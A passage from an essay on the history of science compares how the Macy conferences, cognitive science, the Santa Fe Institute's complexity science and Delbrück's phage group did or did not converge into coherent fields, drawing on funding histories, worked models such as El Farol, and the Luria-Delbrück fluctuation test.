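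Gentner writes that both sides published scathing dismissals and debated fiercely at the society's meetings. Yet the society's journal and conference accepted connectionist work. In 1985 *Cognitive Science* published a learning method for a network called the Boltzmann machine, by David Ackley, Geoffrey Hinton and Terrence Sejnowski. Jeffrey Elman's "Finding Structure in Time", published there in 1990, described a network that learned some of the structure of sentences by predicting the next word. Modern language models train on a similar task, with a different design and far more text.

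Jeffrey Elman moved from linguistics to cognitive science at UCSD and was at first unsure he belonged there. In *Cognitive Science Honors the Memory of Jeffrey Elman*, Marta Kutas recalls his warning to "be wary of definitions that are limiting". Elman thought cognitive science was defined by how people studied a subject, not by the subject itself.

Gentner argues that cognitive science would have missed connectionism if it had settled on a fixed framework early. This is plausible if the framework had been symbolic. Programs would have taught every student that thinking is symbol manipulation, and reviewers trained this way might have seen a network without explicit rules as a return to behaviorism.

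Agreement on problems and tests may have made it easier for dissenters to challenge the dominant view. Rumelhart and McClelland could challenge symbolic theorists because both sides wanted to explain the same facts about children's speech. In machine learning, the shared ImageNet test later helped win over people who had dismissed neural networks. Connectionists also kept the field's broad commitment to representation and computation, which made them easier to accommodate than more radical critics. The idea that cognition takes place in the environment instead of in the head also got a hearing, but it never became mainstream.

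Connectionism would probably have survived without the journal. Rumelhart, Hinton and Ronald Williams published their influential 1986 paper on backpropagation in *Nature*, and deep learning still uses that method to correct connections across many layers. Deep learning's later success also depended on faster computers and larger datasets, which cognitive science did not supply. Cognitive science's openness may therefore have mattered less to AI than to cognitive science itself, which gained a second theory of how the mind could represent things.

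It is less clear that the journal would publish a similar rival now. Gentner complains that reviewers insist on experiments with human subjects even when a paper offers a good computer simulation, and the Boltzmann machine paper had no such experiment.

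## The Santa Fe Institute and complexity science

The physicists and chemists who founded the Santa Fe Institute (SFI) in New Mexico in 1984 wanted to create a general science of systems with many interacting parts, such as cells, cities and stock markets. This aim was broader than that of the founders of cognitive science, who wanted to explain the mind. Ross Ashby and Heinz von Foerster had worked on self-organizing systems more than twenty years earlier, but the founders of SFI had much more powerful computers.

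### The El Farol problem

Herbert Simon, who co-wrote the Logic Theorist, defined a complex system as a large number of parts whose interactions make the behavior of the whole hard to infer, even from full knowledge of the parts and their laws. Bowles quotes this definition in *Friedrich Hayek's Economy of Knowledge* and notes that economists have long studied such systems, though they rarely use the term. Adam Smith, for example, claimed that self-interested people in competitive markets could help produce a well-ordered society.

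In 1994 the economist W. Brian Arthur published a small model of this kind, named after El Farol, a bar near the institute's early home. In the model, 100 people want to go to the bar each Thursday, but only if fewer than 60 turn up. They cannot consult one another and know only the attendance in past weeks. Each person predicts this week's attendance and goes only if the prediction is below 60.

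No prediction can be right if everyone shares it. If everyone expects 40 people, all 100 go, and if everyone expects 80, nobody does. So Arthur gave each person several simple rules for predicting attendance, and each person used whichever had worked best recently.

Suppose there are only three rules, and attendance in the last three weeks was 70, then 80, then 40. Each week some people abandon a rule that did badly for the one that did best:

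| Week | "Same as last week" | "Same as two weeks ago" | "Same as three weeks ago" | Attendance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 people expect 40 and go | 30 people expect 80 and stay home | 20 people expect 70 and stay home | 50 |
| 2 | 60 people expect 50 and go | 20 people expect 40 and go | 20 people expect 80 and stay home | 80 |
| 3 | 40 people expect 80 and stay home | 10 people expect 50 and go | 50 people expect 40 and go | 60 |

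In the second week the third rule is exactly right, so 30 people switch to it. It then predicts an attendance of 40, but 60 people come. If nobody had switched, 40 people would have come and the rule would have been right again.

Arthur ran the model on a computer with many more rules. Attendance never settled, but its average stayed close to 60. If the bar is quiet for a few weeks, more people adopt rules that predict a quiet night, and they fill the bar. If it is crowded, the opposite happens. Complexity scientists call the stable average "emergent" because it results from the interactions and nobody in the model is trying to bring it about. Arthur found it without observing any customers, so it remains open whether real people behave this way.

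### An institute whose members work elsewhere

Li Vigni (2025), in *The Santa Fe Institute's Economic and Geographical Influence on the Computational Bent*, names sixteen founders of the institute, eleven of whom came from Los Alamos, the nearby nuclear weapons laboratory. The chemist George Cowan, a veteran of the atomic bomb project, led them. Cowan had served on the White House Science Council. According to Dillon (2001), in *Review of the Santa Fe Institute*, this experience convinced him that specialists were poorly prepared for broad social problems. In 1982 he began holding weekly discussions with senior colleagues about a new kind of institute.

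The Santa Fe Institute's founders agreed that it should use computers and cross disciplines, but not on what it should study. Some wanted artificial intelligence, and others cognitive science or the life sciences. The physicist Murray Gell-Mann, a Nobel laureate, wanted a synthesis on the scale of plate tectonics. In the autumn of 1984, the group invited about 60 scientists to two workshops to hear what interested them. "We were picking the people, not the topics," wrote George Cowan, one of the founders. Several speakers described how simple elements give rise to complicated phenomena, so the founders chose "complexity" as their subject. They left its meaning unclear so that many sciences would fit.

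The institute was therefore founded before complexity science had any achievement of the kind that Kuhn says first unites a field. Its founders had planned a much larger institution, a university that would grant doctorates. Gell-Mann hoped for an endowment of $300 million. A 1984 document that Li Vigni found in the archives set a target of $230 million, including $80 million for forty professorships, $60 million to hire a hundred scientists, and $20 million for laboratories, offices and seminar rooms. *Conception to birth*, a history German wrote for the institute, gives the actual budget as $83,000 in 1985 and $97,000 in 1986.

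Two federal agencies then rescued the plan on a smaller scale. Cowan knew the head of research at the Department of Energy from the White House council, and the department agreed to give $250,000 a year for four years. The National Science Foundation was harder to persuade. At a dinner in 1986, a former governor of New Mexico asked the foundation's director how it could support anything new when experts reviewed only proposals from their own fields. The director decided to match the Energy Department's grant. The institute's budget passed $1 million by 1988, reached about $12 million in the early 2000s, and was still about that size in 2020.

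Private donors now give the institute more money than federal agencies do, and supplied more than 65 percent of its funding in 2012 (Santa Fe Institute, 2013). This makes it less dependent on any one government office than von Foerster's laboratory was, but more exposed to the stock market. Grant's *Santa Fe Institute hits hard times* reported that the institute, then 24 years old, was cutting back because its managers expected donations to fall.

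The Santa Fe Institute has no departments, tenure or degrees of its own. Its *Complexity Postdoctoral Fellowship*, a 2026 call for applicants, lists 10 resident faculty, 21 postdoctoral researchers, more than 100 external faculty and an average of 1,000 visitors a year. The external faculty have jobs at other institutions and come for repeated short stays. In 2012 they worked at 75 institutions in 16 countries. The resident faculty are temporary too, and in 2025 the institute received more than 125 applications for resident posts with five-year terms, according to *A Message from SFI Vice President for Science*.

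Some researchers welcomed this as an escape. James Crutchfield, a physicist at Berkeley, told Dillon that senior colleagues had urged him to choose between theory and experiment. He also said he was so busy that he met people from his own university mainly at conferences on the other coast. SFI requires officemates to work on different problems or be at different career stages. Several of Dillon's interviewees had learned from colleagues who worked on something else.

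This design costs little, since universities elsewhere pay most of the members, and no single retirement can close the institute. But it also makes a lasting program harder to build. In the 1980s the institute tried to organize formal research networks on topics such as protein structure, theoretical immunology and computational approaches to evolution, but none was ever fully established. The physicist David Pines, another founder, said they ended up with "our own personal networks, period." When Dillon visited in 2001, some researchers wanted more residents and tenured posts so that collaborations would last longer, while others thought the constant turnover kept the institute productive.

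### Citicorp and the economics program

The institute's first formal research program grew out of Citicorp's heavy losses on investments in Latin America. In 1986 the anthropologist Robert Adams, a member of the institute's board, met John Reed, who was about to become Citicorp's chief executive. Reed wanted to know why the bank's economists had not seen the downturn coming, and Adams suggested that the institute might help. After a day of discussion in Santa Fe that August, Reed agreed to pay for a workshop on the economy as an evolving system.

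Ten economists and ten scientists from other fields met for two weeks in 1987, led by two Nobel laureates, the physicist Philip Anderson and the economist Kenneth Arrow. After almost every talk by an economist, the physicists objected to assumptions the economists took for granted, especially that an economy tends toward equilibrium, a state in which nobody has a reason to change what they are doing. Reed then committed $1 million over four years to a program under Arthur, who became the institute's first resident fellow.

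The workshop resembled a Macy conference, but it led to a research program with shared models. These included the El Farol problem and an artificial stock market that Arthur built with the computer scientist John Holland and three colleagues. Simulated traders forecast the price of a share and replaced forecasting rules that did badly. The price stayed close to the value predicted by standard theory when the traders revised their rules slowly, but the market had bubbles and crashes when they revised them quickly. A simulation like this can show that bubbles could arise from traders learning about one another, but not that real bubbles arise this way.

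The program still exists, and its later leaders included the economist Samuel Bowles and the physicist Doyne Farmer. German calls complexity economics an "oft-cited antidote" to the faults of traditional economics, though an institute's own history is weak evidence of its influence. Li Vigni argues in *Hayek at the Santa Fe Institute* that the institute's idea of a "complex adaptive system" makes a competitive, capitalist economy look natural, and that the institute's way of raising money tends to turn science into a commodity. Even if these criticisms are right, they do not show whether the models are accurate.

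### An institute without laboratories

Most complexity institutes own computers and very little other equipment. Many scientists and historians think complexity research has to rely on computers, because equations in which a small change can have a very large effect are usually too hard to solve by hand. Li Vigni objects that biologists and social scientists studied complicated systems long before they had computers. Someone who wants to understand a city can interview its residents as well as simulate it.

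SFI's founders expected to do experiments. Its 1984 articles of incorporation allowed it to run laboratories, and Gell-Mann told colleagues that it would combine theory with experiment, leaving only very expensive work, such as high-energy physics, to others. The biologist Stuart Kauffman remembers that the early members considered a large site west of town that might have had room for laboratories.

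They could not afford such a campus. The institute rented a former convent in 1987 and decided in the early 1990s to buy a mansion in the hills above Santa Fe with money Cowan donated. Future neighbors worried about traffic and the loss of open land, and some suspected that the institute was a government think tank that would quickly expand. The institute's managers replied that a developer might otherwise build twenty-two houses on the land. They also promised that "student 'pollution'" would be minor.

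In 1993 the city approved the purchase on conditions that ruled out dormitories and laboratories. The institute had already offered not to use hazardous materials. Its vice president, Bruce Abell, told the city board that "the only experiments are conducted on whiteboards and computers", and that nobody was considering laboratories.

An institute of this kind is easy to copy, since it needs only offices, computers and a budget for visitors. SFI replaced its computing cluster for $50,000 in 2013, and its technology spending in 2019 and 2020 was about 2 percent of its budget. Li Vigni visited about a dozen complexity institutes in Europe and the United States and found that most also did almost all their work on computers. One exception, the BioEmergences laboratory near Paris, films developing organisms through microscopes and combines the images with simulations.

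The dispute with the neighbors probably mattered less than the lack of money. The institute had already gone nine years without a laboratory when the city imposed its conditions, and in Li Vigni's account the ban ruled out something the budget had already made unlikely. Physics also played a large part. Many of the founders had used simulations in their work on nuclear weapons, and physicists are used to looking for simple laws behind complicated events. The dispute could have influenced institutes in Paris or Barcelona only through SFI's example, since Santa Fe's zoning rules did not apply to them. Li Vigni suggests that the field might have developed differently with $100 million or more, which is plausible but cannot be confirmed from archives.

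### Why complexity science did not become a discipline

The institute became a model for others, though it did not create the discipline its founders wanted. In an earlier study, Li Vigni cites an approximate list of more than sixty complexity institutes around the world. Their number grew from about ten in 1994 to twenty in 2001 and sixty in 2010, then leveled off. Some now seem to be inactive. More than a thousand students attended SFI's summer schools between 1988 and 2010.

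Li Vigni thinks a discipline must reproduce itself, and to do that a field has to train people for jobs that exist. Complexity science has few doctoral programs or handbooks, and a degree in it does not qualify anyone for a profession. A young physicist who has spent several years modeling social behavior may have to persuade a physics department that the work contains enough physics. The external-faculty model makes this harder, because members return to departments that hire and promote people for other reasons.

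Only six of the 115 complexity scientists Li Vigni interviewed still supported the idea of complexity as a discipline. Five of those six were what Li Vigni calls scientific entrepreneurs, people who sought money and institutions for the field. Others described complexity as a "frame of mind" or an "umbrella", and many avoided the word in their own work. A German biophysicist recalled that colleagues had refused to put "complexity" in a project's title because they thought it "too oversold".

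Funding made the complexity science label more attractive. A British mathematician who evaluated projects for the European Commission estimated that the Commission spent more than €100 million on complex systems between 2004 and 2015. A Commission project officer said some applicants claimed to have ideas from complexity science when they did not. The Soviet government had created a similar incentive by funding almost anything called cybernetics.

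Li Vigni calls complexity science a "scientific platform", where researchers from several specialties meet to share tools, money and prestige before returning to their own disciplines. Many are in a minority within those disciplines. Geographers who use mathematical models, for example, can find allies among physicists when other geographers dismiss their methods as too simple. The vague definition of complexity science helps, because a specialist in ant colonies and a specialist in financial markets can both belong without having to agree on much.

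Li Vigni drew on 198 interviews with 170 people, the institute's archives and forty issues of its bulletin. The interviews are good evidence of how researchers present themselves and why they use the label. They are less reliable as a survey of the field, because Li Vigni concentrated on SFI and the main Paris institute, and the other researchers came from a few European countries and some American states. Li Vigni looked at institutes elsewhere only briefly, online. The archives show what the founders planned and what their successors promised the city, but the institute wrote the bulletin partly for its donors. Recollections are also a weak guide to causes. In 2021, almost thirty years after the purchase of the mansion, the physicist Daniel Stein, an early member, wrote that he "suspect[ed]" it had ended the debate about experiments.

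### Does complexity have common principles?

A field can do without departments if its members agree on what they are studying, but complexity scientists have never agreed on how to define complexity. In 2001 the physicist Seth Lloyd listed about forty measures of it. Some measure how hard a thing is to describe, others how hard it is to make, and others how organized it is.

These measures can give opposite results. The sequence 01010101 can be described as "01, four times", and the description hardly grows if the sequence continues for a million digits. A million coin tosses usually have no such short description, so they are extremely complex by the first kind of measure. Gell-Mann preferred to measure the length of a description of only a thing's regularities. Coin tosses have almost none, so they are very simple by his measure. A living cell would be complex by either measure.

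Researchers in different disciplines also emphasize different things. Li Vigni finds that biologists mostly talk about self-organization and evolution, physicists about phase transitions (sudden changes of state, as when water freezes), and geographers about the paths along which cities develop. Biologists have their own disagreement about the definition of life, as Li Vigni notes, and it does their field little harm. But they share organisms and experiments, whereas the founders of SFI had offered the general idea of complexity as what would unify their field.

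In June 1995 the journalist John Horgan attacked the institute in *Scientific American* under the headline "From Complexity to Perplexity". He accused it of promising more than its results supported, and some of his best evidence came from its own associates. The mathematical biologist Jack Cowan, one of its early members, complained that some of its theorists had too high a "mouth-to-brain ratio". The institute also did research on artificial life, which uses simulations to study the general principles of living things. The evolutionary biologist John Maynard Smith, who had twice spent a week there, called this research "basically a fact-free science". He was himself a pioneer of mathematical biology, so he was not simply objecting to theory.

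According to Li Vigni, the institute responded to the criticism by dropping some people and officially giving up the search for a general theory of complex adaptive systems. Ellen Goldberg, the microbiologist who became its president soon afterward, told Dillon that many of the accusations were wrong, but that she could see why a journalist might lose patience with the "hand-waving". The institute began to favor postdoctoral applicants who planned to collect data or do experiments elsewhere. Dillon concluded that the institute was thriving by 2001, though he based this on a week's visit and interviews with twelve people who worked there.

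After 1995, the institute's researchers looked for narrower principles that still applied across several subjects. Their best-known examples are scaling laws, which have the form *Y = cNᵇ*, where *N* is size, *Y* is a quantity that changes with size, and *c* and *b* are constants. For example, an animal's energy use grows roughly as its weight to the power of three quarters, so an animal 10,000 times as heavy as another needs only about 1,000 times as much energy. In 1997 the physicist Geoffrey West and the ecologists James Brown and Brian Enquist derived this exponent from the geometry of branching networks, such as blood vessels, that must reach every part of the body.

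West and other colleagues later applied the same kind of formula to cities. In a 2007 study, they found that wages and economic output grew faster than population, with an exponent of about 1.15. At that rate, a city with twice as many people produces about 2.2 times as much, or 11 percent more per person. This claim was more precise than anything the founders had said about complexity in general, and other researchers could test it. In 2015, Elsa Arcaute and colleagues tested it in England and Wales, trying many ways of drawing city boundaries, and found that most quantities grew in proportion to population.

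Even if both laws are correct, they may not have a common cause. An animal's energy use grows more slowly than its weight, whereas a city's output grows faster than its population. West and his colleagues explain the first by the efficiency of blood vessels and the second by the number of contacts among people. The two theories share a method, since both analyze data in the same way and focus on networks, but they do not establish a common law.

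More recently, the institute's press has made a historical case for the field's unity with the collection *Foundational Papers in Complexity Science*. In it, present-day researchers introduce older papers that the editors believe laid the field's foundations. Bowles's essay, for instance, introduces Friedrich Hayek's argument that market prices gather knowledge scattered among many people.

The network scientist Petter Holme objects that many of these papers did not start research that led to today's complexity science, and that some founded quite different fields. He also points out that the editors considered only journal articles, which excludes books such as John von Neumann's on machines that copy themselves. Holme proposes five additions, including a 1913 paper on the pecking order of hens and a 1923 paper on perception from the Gestalt school, whose ideas McCulloch and Pitts attacked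 at the Macy conferences. His list makes the canon even more varied. If so many unrelated works can plausibly count as foundations, it is hard to say what shared body of research later researchers built on them.

### Network science and other offshoots

The institute can survive without settling this question. It has changed its aims several times since 1984 and needs only enough donors and interested visitors. Complexity science as a whole has done less well, but some specialties that grew up around it, above all network science, have done better.

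Network scientists model a system as points and the links between them. In 1998 Duncan Watts and Steven Strogatz used such a model to explain how a large society can be a "small world". Suppose 1,000 people stand in a circle and each knows only the five nearest people on either side. A message passed from friend to friend then takes about 50 steps, on average, to reach another person. Replacing one link in a hundred with a link to a random person cuts that average to a small fraction, because each shortcut shortens the routes between many pairs of people. The same calculation works for power grids and networks of nerve cells.

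Li Vigni thinks the success of network theory very likely explains why so many complexity institutes opened in the early 2000s. Network scientists have since founded their own society, conference and journals, and Northeastern University in Boston awards doctorates in the subject. By Li Vigni's standard, network science has gone further than complexity science. Researchers in other areas are also founding more specialized institutions. The Santa Fe Institute's *Complexity researchers launch new journal for systems ecology* describes a journal for ecologists who work on well-defined questions about whole systems.

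SFI can take only part of the credit for network science. Sociologists were comparing real social networks with random ones in the 1930s, and Holme would rather not count the subject as complexity science. But the institute helped physicists apply their methods to other subjects. The physicist Mark Newman, who came to SFI in 1996, told Dillon that he would read the main sociological works on social networks and then look for a sociologist to work with. The sociologist could warn him about problems that others had already solved, and Newman could contribute mathematics that sociologists rarely used.

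Other offshoots had to prove themselves to specialists in the fields they entered. Public health officials were at first reluctant to accept physicists who modeled epidemics on networks, but they gradually accepted some of them, partly because the models made successful predictions. Geographers who use similar tools have had less success with their critics, who consider the methods reductive.

Epidemiologists, ecologists and sociologists who use network models can still read and use one another's methods, so this is not full fragmentation. Cybernetics left behind groups with much less in common. But the exchange has often gone in one direction. The physicist Ricard Solé, who also has a degree in biology, told Dillon that physics had been very useful to him in biology, but biology had not noticeably changed how he did physics. He expected that to change as biologists developed more theory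 of their own.

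## The phage group: a small community that did converge

Max Delbrück, the biophysicist who came to the fifth Macy conference in 1948 and never returned, later called it "vacuous in the extreme and positively inane". Whitaker points out that he said this to the historian Steve Heims in the 1960s, by which time his displeasure may have grown. Talks about language had also filled the first day and may have left little attention for genetics. But Delbrück could compare the conference with the scientific community he was already building on nearly opposite lines. While the Macy members came from many disciplines to talk about many problems, the members of his phage group shared one question, how genes copy themselves, and tried to answer it by experimenting on a few viruses.

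### A virus that anyone could count

Delbrück trained as a theoretical physicist. In 1932 he heard Niels Bohr suggest that living things might resemble light, which physicists can describe as waves or as particles but not as both at once. In the same way, it might be impossible to observe an organism as a living thing and as a collection of molecules at the same time. Delbrück turned to biology to look for such a paradox. He never found one, but his colleagues could do the same experiments without sharing his hope.

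In 1937 Max Delbrück went to the California Institute of Technology (Caltech) on a Rockefeller Foundation fellowship to learn the genetics of fruit flies. In *Max Delbrück* (1979), an interview with Carolyn Harding, he recalled that he could not follow the papers, in which "every genotype was about a mile long". Then Emory Ellis, a chemist in the same building, showed him bacteriophages, or phages, viruses that infect bacteria.

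A phage is too small to see with an ordinary microscope. But if a researcher puts one on a dish covered with bacteria, its descendants kill the bacteria around it, leaving a clear spot about a millimeter wide by the next morning. Researchers can therefore count viruses by counting the spots. Ellis had done this with some pipettes and dishes, two pieces of sterilizing equipment and a liter of Los Angeles sewage, from which he isolated the phage. One infected bacterium releases about 200 new phages within half an hour, so the virus's genes must be copying themselves very quickly. Delbrück thought he had found "something like atoms in biology".

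Ellis left the work after a year because the donor who paid for his fellowship wanted research on cancer. The Rockefeller Foundation, which funded Delbrück, was more flexible. It renewed his fellowship and, when that ran out and he was living on borrowed money, told him about a job teaching physics at Vanderbilt University in Nashville. It then paid half of his $2,500 salary on the understanding that he would have half his time for research.

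In his memoir of Delbrück for the National Academy of Sciences, William Hayes credits Delbrück with giving phage research continuity. Macfarlane Burnet and Martin Schlesinger had done highly original work on phages before him, but Schlesinger died in 1936, Burnet soon changed fields, and neither left followers.

### The treaty, the course and the meetings

At the end of 1940, Delbrück met Salvador Luria, an Italian refugee who was studying phages in New York. They began spending their summers at the Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory on Long Island. By 1943 they were also in touch with Alfred Hershey, a microbiologist in St. Louis. Delbrück and Luria were enemy aliens, and Delbrück joked that Hershey was another misfit.

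Most phage researchers then used viruses and bacteria they had isolated themselves. If two laboratories got different results, they could not easily tell whether one had made a mistake or their viruses were different. In 1944 Delbrück negotiated what became known as the "phage treaty", in which researchers agreed to concentrate on seven phages, named T1 to T7, that all infect strain B of the gut bacterium *Escherichia coli*. This gave them a common model system, so a laboratory in St. Louis could check a measurement made in Nashville.

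The yearly course at Cold Spring Harbor began in 1945. Delbrück thought the idea came mainly from Luria, who believed phage research would not become important unless more people joined it. Delbrück had already tried to teach the subject to undergraduates at Vanderbilt, but they could not divide 50 million by 30,000. Applicants for the course therefore had to pass a test on multiplying and dividing large numbers, some calculus, and the properties of exponential functions. They did not need to be biologists, and the physicist Leo Szilard took the course in 1947.

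The course ran for 26 years and taught more than 400 people. Of about 130 students in the first ten courses, at least 30 became recognized phage researchers or bacterial geneticists. Delbrück told Harding that only a few had taken up phage work, but the course had also produced many people who could understand the phage literature. These readers probably mattered too, since a small field needs people outside it who can judge its results.

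Delbrück also organized meetings. Only eight people came to the first, in Nashville in 1947. The meetings moved to Cold Spring Harbor in 1950 and took place there every year until 1981, with hundreds of participants. Delbrück said that the group's first principle "had to be openness", which he had copied from Bohr's circle in Copenhagen. Members were supposed to tell one another what they were doing and thinking, and not to care who got the credit.

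The phage group tested newcomers' skills and then taught them its methods, whereas members of the Macy conferences mostly invited people they knew. The phage group's leader, Delbrück, was hard to convince. According to Ellis, Delbrück's first words on seeing Ellis's results were "I don't believe it". Thomas Anderson, an electron microscopist who worked with the group, remembered Delbrück's early papers as a "little green island of logic" among conflicting reports and pointless quarrels.

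### The fluctuation test

When researchers add phages to a billion bacteria, nearly all the bacteria die. A few survive, and their descendants are resistant to the virus. By the early 1940s, bacteriologists had disagreed about why for some twenty years. Some thought contact with the virus made a few bacteria resistant. Others thought a few had already become resistant by mutation, and the virus killed the rest. Nobody could check directly, because the only way to find a resistant bacterium was to expose it to the virus. The proportion of survivors also varied so much from day to day that the results did not seem reproducible.

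Luria found a solution in February 1943, at a faculty dance, while watching a colleague play a slot machine. The machine usually paid nothing and occasionally paid a jackpot. Mutations would produce a similar pattern in growing cultures, with few or no resistant bacteria in most cultures and very many in an occasional one. A bacterium that mutates with two doublings left leaves four resistant descendants, while one that mutates with eight left leaves 256.

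Luria therefore grew many small cultures, each from a few bacteria, and then exposed them all to the virus. If the virus caused resistance, every bacterium would have the same small chance of surviving. The number of survivors would vary between cultures only as much as random samples do, with a variance (the average squared distance from the mean) about equal to the mean. If mutation caused resistance, most cultures would have few resistant bacteria or none, a few would have very many, and the variance would be much larger than the mean.

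In an introduction to Luria and Delbrück's paper, Robert Robbins illustrates the difference with 64 bacteria, 12 of them resistant. If someone mixes them and divides them at random into eight equal groups, the mean is 1.5 resistant bacteria per group and the variance is usually close to 1.5. If each group instead descends from one ancestor, one group might have eight resistant bacteria, another four and the other six none. The mean is still 1.5, but the variance is 7.75.

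Delbrück worked out the mathematical theory within two weeks of Luria's letter. They reported the results in Luria and Delbrück (1943), *Mutations of Bacteria from Virus Sensitivity to Virus Resistance*. Ten samples from a single culture had a mean of 16.7 resistant bacteria and a variance of 15, so the counting method was reliable. In 87 separate cultures, the mean was 28.6 and the variance was 6,431. Twenty-nine of these cultures had no resistant bacteria, while four had more than 200 each. This variation showed that the bacteria had mutated before they were exposed to the virus.

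The same experiment gives the mutation rate. Suppose a culture of *N* bacteria has *m* mutations on average. Each bacterium then has about an *m/N* chance of mutating, and the chance that none mutates is (1 − *m/N*)ᴺ, which is very close to e⁻ᵐ when *N* is large. The share *p* of cultures with no resistant bacteria should therefore be e⁻ᵐ, so *m* = −ln *p*.

For example, if 55 percent of the cultures have no resistant bacteria, *m* is −ln 0.55, or about 0.6 mutations per culture. If each culture has 200 million bacteria, the rate is 0.6 divided by 200 million, or about 3 in a billion per cell. In the real experiment, 29 of 87 cultures had no resistant bacteria, which gives 1.10 mutations per culture. Each culture had 240 million bacteria, so the rate was a little under 5 in a billion per cell. That rate is for Luria and Delbrück's unit of time, which was about 1.4 times as long as one division,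 so the rate per division was 3.2 in a billion.

Earlier bacteriologists had tried to compare the proportion of resistant bacteria, which depends mostly on luck. One laboratory could find none and another 300 in identical cultures without either making an error. This variation had looked like bad technique, but the researchers now measured it. If each laboratory grew enough cultures and used the share with no survivors to estimate the mutation rate, their estimates should be similar.

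The laboratories still had to use the same calculation. Luria and Delbrück also estimated the rate from the average number of resistant bacteria. In ten experiments, this gave rates between 11 and 41 in a billion, a narrow range given that the bacteria divided almost twice as fast in one growth medium as in the other. But for the experiment with 87 cultures, the estimate was 24 in a billion, about five times the rate calculated from the share of cultures with no resistant bacteria, because a few large jackpots had raised the average.

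The test was an exemplar in Kuhn's sense, because a student who knew some calculus and had a stack of dishes could repeat it and then apply it to another trait. Microbiologists still use it. *Complementary killing activities of Pbunavirus LS1 and Bruynoghevirus LUZ24 phages* divided a bacterial culture among 90 small wells, counted the wells in which every bacterium died, and used the same formula.

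Luria and Delbrück were also lucky in their choice of bacteria. Greenspan and Kukan (2024), in *The Luria-Delbrück Fluctuation Test*, explain that about half of bacteria may have CRISPR-Cas, a defense that lets them acquire heritable resistance from contact with a virus. Strain B, which Luria and Delbrück used, has no working version. With a different strain, the results would probably have been harder to interpret, and a community that had agreed to study only that strain might have been confused for years. The paper itself warned that other bacteria might behave differently.

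### Mullins's account of the group's growth

The sociologist Nicholas Mullins studied the group's growth in *The development of a scientific specialty* (Mullins, 1972). Quality Research International's *Social Research Glossary* describes the general model that grew out of his work on the phage group. In this model, a scientific community begins as a loose group, becomes a network of people who communicate regularly, then a cluster around a few leaders and places, and finally a specialty. If the cluster succeeds, it breaks up, because its students have successful careers and one institution can no longer hold them all. Most groups never get this far, and whether they do depends on having a research program.

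The dates and numbers in Hayes's memoir fit this sequence fairly well. Delbrück and Luria were a loose group of two in 1940. The course and the first meeting turned their contacts into a network, though only eight people attended that meeting. A cluster formed after Delbrück returned to Caltech as a professor in 1947. The National Academies' *Biographical Memoirs* (1993), which includes the memoir, quotes a description of Cold Spring Harbor as the group's Mecca and Delbrück's laboratory as its "Vatican", where most of the disciples "took their orders". By the time the meetings attracted hundreds, phage research was an established specialty.

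However, Mullins developed the model partly from the phage group, so the group's fit with it is weak evidence that other sciences must grow the same way. The comparison with a Vatican also suggests that the group's openness had limits. Members could say what they liked, but one man strongly influenced which questions they thought worth asking.

### Other schools and the founders' legend

According to *When does Information become Knowledge?* (Wyatt, 1972), many people regard a 1944 paper by Oswald Avery, Colin MacLeod and Maclyn McCarty as the start of molecular biology. Their discovery came from outside the phage group, in work on the bacteria that cause pneumonia. They found that an extract from one strain could permanently change another, and that the active substance was DNA.

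Delbrück knew about this work early. He and Luria had visited Avery, and in 1943 he read a long letter in which Avery described the result. Delbrück remembered it as a "total shock". Many scientists suspected that a trace of protein in the extract was responsible. The phage group produced its own famous evidence for DNA only in 1952, when Hershey and Martha Chase showed that mainly the phage's DNA enters the bacterium.

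Delbrück's attitude to chemistry may have contributed to the delay. He was impatient with biochemists who traced how cells convert one small molecule into another, because he thought this work would never explain how a gene copies itself. In 1978 he still considered his doubts appropriate, but admitted he might have been "glib and arrogant" about them. The group agreed so closely on which experiments were worth doing that it could easily undervalue other kinds of evidence.

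Other schools contributed at least as much to the answer. In 1953 James Watson, who had been Luria's student, and Francis Crick proposed that DNA is a double helix whose two strands can each serve as a pattern for a new partner. They relied on X-ray studies of DNA by Rosalind Franklin and Maurice Wilkins, who belonged to a separate tradition of working out the structures of large molecules. Biochemists then discovered much of how cells copy DNA and use it to make proteins.

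The phage group's prominence in histories of molecular biology is partly its own doing. In 1966 Watson and two other scientists edited *Phage and the Origins of Molecular Biology*, a book of recollections. John Kendrew, who had used X-rays to find the structure of a protein, complained in a review that the book neglected his school. Hayes was a bacterial geneticist, and his memoir relies heavily on such recollections.

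Other schools also described the field in ways that suited them. Olby (1990), in *The Molecular Revolution in Biology*, notes that in 1968 a group of British experts led by Kendrew wrote that molecular biology was based largely on physics, chemistry and mathematics, and did not mention biology. The group also acknowledged that many biochemists resented the term "molecular biology" because they felt they had explored the subject first.

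### Rockefeller money and a problem that was ready

Historians disagree about how much the Rockefeller Foundation shaped molecular biology. Warren Weaver, who ran its natural sciences program, was using the field's name by 1938, and the foundation paid for physicists and chemists in many laboratories to work on biological problems. Lily Kay argued in *The Molecular Vision of Life* (1993) that this money strongly influenced what biologists studied, while Pnina Abir-Am has questioned whether the foundation's policy deserves so much credit.

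The foundation gave the phage group small but well-timed sums and did not have to pay for a large institute. It brought Delbrück to the United States, helped him find a job when he had no income, and let him choose his own problem. Ellis had to give up phages because his donor did not allow him that choice. The foundation and a small medical charity, the Dazian Foundation, also contributed to the cost of the fluctuation experiments.

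The problem may also have been ready to be solved, regardless of who organized the work. Burnet had anticipated one of Delbrück's main methods, and Helmut Ruska in Germany had photographed phages with an electron microscope before Luria and Anderson did.

In the early 1950s Delbrück began studying how organisms sense their surroundings and chose another simple organism, the fungus *Phycomyces*, whose stalks grow toward light. From 1965 he organized eight workshops on it at Cold Spring Harbor, each about two months long, and more than 100 people attended. The leader, the place and much of the method were the same as with phages, but *Phycomyces* never became as important to the study of the senses as phages had been to genetics, so Delbrück's style of organization was evidently not enough by itself.

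A promising problem was not enough either. Phages were already cheap and easy to count in the early 1930s, when Burnet and Schlesinger were working on them, but no lasting community formed until Delbrück and Luria began recruiting and training people.

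## Which institutional features went with convergence

The phage group is the only one of these communities that clearly converged. Its members agreed on a question, which organisms to study and what would count as an answer. Cognitive scientists converged partway. Most accepted that thinking involves representations and computation, but they never agreed on a curriculum or a core theory. The Macy group, the American cyberneticians who came after it, and complexity scientists did not converge, although some specialties that grew out of their work did.

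The table compares the cases by the five features of organization and by three outcomes that people often mistake for convergence.

| Case | Funding | Membership | Shared problem | Formalism or model system | Training, jobs and journals | Organization survived? | Field institutionalized? | Ideas spread? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Macy group | One charity, for seven years | About 20 regulars, mostly invited by people they knew | None | Feedback; the logical neuron | None | No | No | Yes, across many disciplines |
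| Later US cybernetics | Mostly military grants | Open, but few joined | None | Feedback; later, the role of the observer | A small society; a few short-lived degree programs | The society did, the main laboratory did not | Barely | Yes, often without the name |
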